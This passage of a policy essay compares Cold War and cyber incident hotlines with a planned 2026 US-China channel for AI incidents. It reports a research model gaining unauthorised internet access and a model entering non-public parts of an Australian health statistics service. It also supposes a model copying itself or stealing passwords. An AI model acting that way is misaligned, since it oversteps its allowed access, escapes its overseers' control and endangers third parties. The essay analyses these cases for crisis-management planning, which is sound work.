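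It is hard to say how much the hotline helped. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, question the two leaders' praise for it. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages remain secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without the line. The 1967 record is good evidence that the leaders read and answered each other's messages, but it does little to show that the hotline prevented a clash.

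In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on which nuclear incidents they would warn each other about. According to PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, these included any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The word "unexplained" is useful because it lets a government report an event before it knows the cause, which could take weeks to find in an AI incident.

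### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other and aircraft made threatening passes. Naval staffs negotiated an agreement to prevent such incidents in two nine-day sessions, with little political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed it in May 1972. As the Federation of American Scientists explains, each navy reports incidents through attachés in the other's capital, normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, and meets the other navy every year to review complaints.

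The people at these reviews knew the subject and could change their own fleets' behaviour. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the head of the American delegation told its members before the first review in 1973 to take no interest in secrets and to listen as much as they talked.

The reviews also continued when US-Soviet relations were poor. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County* and considered postponing that year's meeting. A legal adviser objected that Moscow might then say the agreement had been broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish entertainment. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary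 said that the Soviets had stopped certain practices after the Americans raised them, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

A harder test came that September, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then obstructed the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested through the agreement, and the harassment ended.

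Winkler says that incidents fell substantially in the first decade but does not give a count, and most of the witnesses are American officers who took part. Relations between the two countries were also improving when the agreement began. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, meetings were sometimes several years apart, and Russian aircraft made several dangerously close passes in 2016 and 2017. The agreement sets no minimum distance, because the US Navy opposed one, so the two sides can still disagree about what counts as too close.

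A later US-Soviet agreement, from 1989, set out what the receiver of a warning must do. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes its rule on interference with military command networks. A side that detects interference may notify the other, which must promptly stop it if its own activities are the cause. This rule has the victim send the warning, whereas Bessent's version of the AI channel would leave the warning to the model's own country, although the victim may well notice the problem first.

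### Nuclear and industrial accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad. Five months after the accident, states adopted a convention on early notification, which now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

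The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents that could send enough radioactive material across a border to affect another state's safety. The reporting state must give the time, place and nature of the accident at once, and details such as measurements and weather as they become available. It can provide information in confidence. Each party must also name contact points and answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to, which probably made the convention easier to sign.

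The main weakness of nuclear accident notification is that the country with the accident decides whether to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, revealing a release that no state had reported. An AI incident may leave no trace abroad that anyone would recognize, so a failure to report it would be much harder to detect.

The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs a similar system for chemical and other industrial accidents. It has separate forms for early warnings, fuller information and requests for help, so a sender can raise the alarm before all the facts are known. Contacts also take part in regular tests, according to UNECE's *Industrial Accident Notification System Manual* (2018).

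### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998. President Clinton used it that year to ask Jiang Zemin to help persuade Pakistan not to test nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2023), a research institute in Singapore. The two countries added a defence hotline in 2008. It is really a procedure for requesting a call, and the other side has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

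The table draws on Fortune and on Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*. It covers American attempts to reach Chinese leaders or officers by any route, not only the two lines.

| Year | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang refuses Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | US and Chinese military aircraft collide | The Foreign Ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
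| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | "It just rang"; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | China fears a US attack before the presidential election | A US general reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House visits Taiwan | US defence chiefs cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declines the call |

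Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this pattern. Chinese officials below the top cannot speak until the leadership has settled on a position, and may face suspicion if they speak sooner. Many Chinese strategists also think that a hotline encourages the United States to take risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. In 2020, by contrast, China wanted to know what the Americans intended. Beijing does accept some hotlines. It has avoided using one with the Philippines but agreed to set one up with Vietnam, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

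A warning that an American model had entered Chinese networks would give Beijing information it needed, as in 2020, but it would also be an American explanation of an American mistake, as in 1999. A written message might avoid some of this difficulty, because an official can read it without being authorised to negotiate. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's idea of a text-only line on which a junior official can acknowledge a message without formally replying.

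### Computer emergencies

Computer security teams have had more practice with warning channels than diplomats have. In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm crippled thousands of machines on the early internet, and the US government funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Other teams followed, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which China's national team later joined. A team that sees an attack coming from machines abroad can send their addresses to its counterpart in that country and ask for help shutting the machines down. The two teams can cooperate without agreeing on who is behind the attack.

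Computer emergency response teams label messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, from red, for the named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. Nobody can enforce the labels. Teams follow them mainly because they want to keep receiving messages. Politics can still disrupt the exchange, as in 2019, when the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls.

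The US-China cyber agreement of September 2015, best known for its pledge against stealing trade secrets, also covered warnings. Both governments promised to respond promptly to requests for help against malicious cyber activity, and agreed to hold regular high-level talks and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. The hotline began in 2016, according to Freeman and McFarland. China had suspended an earlier working group on cybersecurity in 2014, after the United States indicted Chinese hackers.

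Experts disagree about whether the 2015 agreement reduced hacking. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups it linked to China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictments and changes in China's armed forces may explain part of it, and some groups may have become better at hiding. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. All this is weak evidence about whether the hotline worked. Data on how many requests each side answered, and how quickly, would be a better test, but none is public.

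The UN has tackled the smaller problem of finding the right person to call. In 2023, its members agreed to create a directory of contacts for serious computer incidents, which opened in May 2024. More than 100 states have named diplomatic or technical contacts, and UN staff check periodically that they respond. States don't have to send warnings or act on them, but joining takes few resources, and a country without an AI testing institute can use the directory as easily as the United States can.

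### The AI channel in mid-November 2026

Two months after Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the public still did not know who would staff it or what would trigger a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled more in private.

| Need | Precedent | AI channel |
|---|---|---|
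| Named contacts | Contact points under the 1986 convention | Not public |
| Threshold | The nuclear triggers of 1971 | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Message format | UNECE's separate forms | Not public |
| Authority to answer | Naval staffs able to change their own practices | Bessent leads for the US; China's host is unclear |
| Regular tests | UN checks on listed contacts | Not public |
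| Protection for the sender | Confidential information under the 1986 convention | Not public |

Proposed thresholds vary a good deal. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell suggested a hotline with China for major malfunctions, loss of control and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

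A low threshold would produce many messages. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a British count of 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026. If officials spent two hours on each, that month's cases would take 612 hours, or nearly four people working full time. The two governments could avoid this by keeping urgent warnings rare and putting minor cases in a regular summary.

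The commentary also raises the question of who decides that an incident threatens national security. It cites a CNN report that a chatbot used by American military analysts had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear parts to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped the operation. The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the channel, but neither government has linked the two. Nobody had lost control of the model, so a narrow definition of an AI incident would exclude the case, even though it could have ended in shooting.

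*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes adapting existing defence communication lines to deal with military AI in the physical world, which might cover a case like this one. It also proposes that the two governments review each incident together. The naval agreement supports that idea, since its annual reviews gave both sides a reason to change how they behaved.

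Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. They would run the AI channel through civilian agencies, which they think political shocks are less likely to disrupt. They suggest that the State Department lead the American side, with technical help from CAISI, and that China's Foreign Ministry work with the country's internet regulator.

### A research model gets onto the internet

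OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The US-China channel did not exist yet.

The case for a warning would depend on what the model did with its access. Limited access that the company had already cut off would not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, because nobody would need an urgent, large-scale response. Under a threshold like the nuclear convention's, American officials would ask whether the effects had crossed a border or still might. They would want to know whether the model had entered systems in China, or left a copy of itself or stolen passwords anywhere. The table gives three hypothetical answers.

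| What the logs show | What Washington sends | What Beijing can do |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful contact with outside systems | A short entry in the next regular summary | Ask Chinese developers to check for the same gap |
| Too little to rule out contact with China | A provisional warning with times and addresses | Search Chinese logs and report any match |
| Entry into Chinese systems | An immediate warning | Block the addresses, isolate the machines and tell their owners |

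OpenAI would have to tell an American agency first, and CAISI would be the obvious choice because it already works with the company. CAISI would help the State Department write the message to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. China's computer emergency centre would probably do the search, so it should receive the technical details directly. Delaying the warning 48 hours for a formal call would make it much less useful.

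The weakest step may be the one inside the United States. Neither government's September text specifies when a company must report an incident to its own authorities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. In November, NIST still listed incident-information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

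A channel between two countries also leaves out other countries that may be harmed. OpenAI said that in June, during an internal exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia would have needed a warning, most naturally through the UN directory or its existing ties with Washington.

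### Whether a warning invites exploitation

A country that sends a warning reveals to a rival that a company has lost control of something. If a model escaped through a flaw in common software, the rival's intelligence service could learn of the flaw from the warning and try it on American laboratories before anyone repaired it. The danger is greater if criminals steal a model's weights, one of the cases for which Elmgren and Koh want a channel, because telling Beijing which server holds the stolen copy would also show Chinese intelligence where to find it.

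Senders can reduce this risk by leaving out the method, as the American encryption warning did, or by waiting a few hours until engineers have fixed the vulnerability. A promise of confidentiality can limit embarrassment but will not stop an intelligence service from using the information. The other country most needs the warning when the incident has already reached it. The extra risk is also lowest then, because its experts can study the attack on their own machines. For stolen weights, it may be wiser to contact the company that runs the server and warn the other government only in general terms.

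Supporters of the channel reply that regular, low-level use would make both sides more ready to use it in an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". The record only partly supports this. Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but according to a former Pentagon official, anything sensitive went to the leadership and no answer came back. The Moscow hotline had carried little except greetings when Kosygin first used it in earnest. The naval reviews are better evidence for the argument, because the officers discussed real complaints.

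For AI, each government could send the other a few minor incidents every three months, after engineers had fixed the faults. The reports would reveal little an attacker could use. The exchange would test whether the addresses arrived in a usable form and whether the recipients asked sensible questions.

Even a well-used arrangement can stop for political reasons. In 2022, Beijing cancelled maritime talks between the American and Chinese militaries over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If the AI talks also stopped, the two governments could still send the network addresses to block over a text line they had agreed to keep open.
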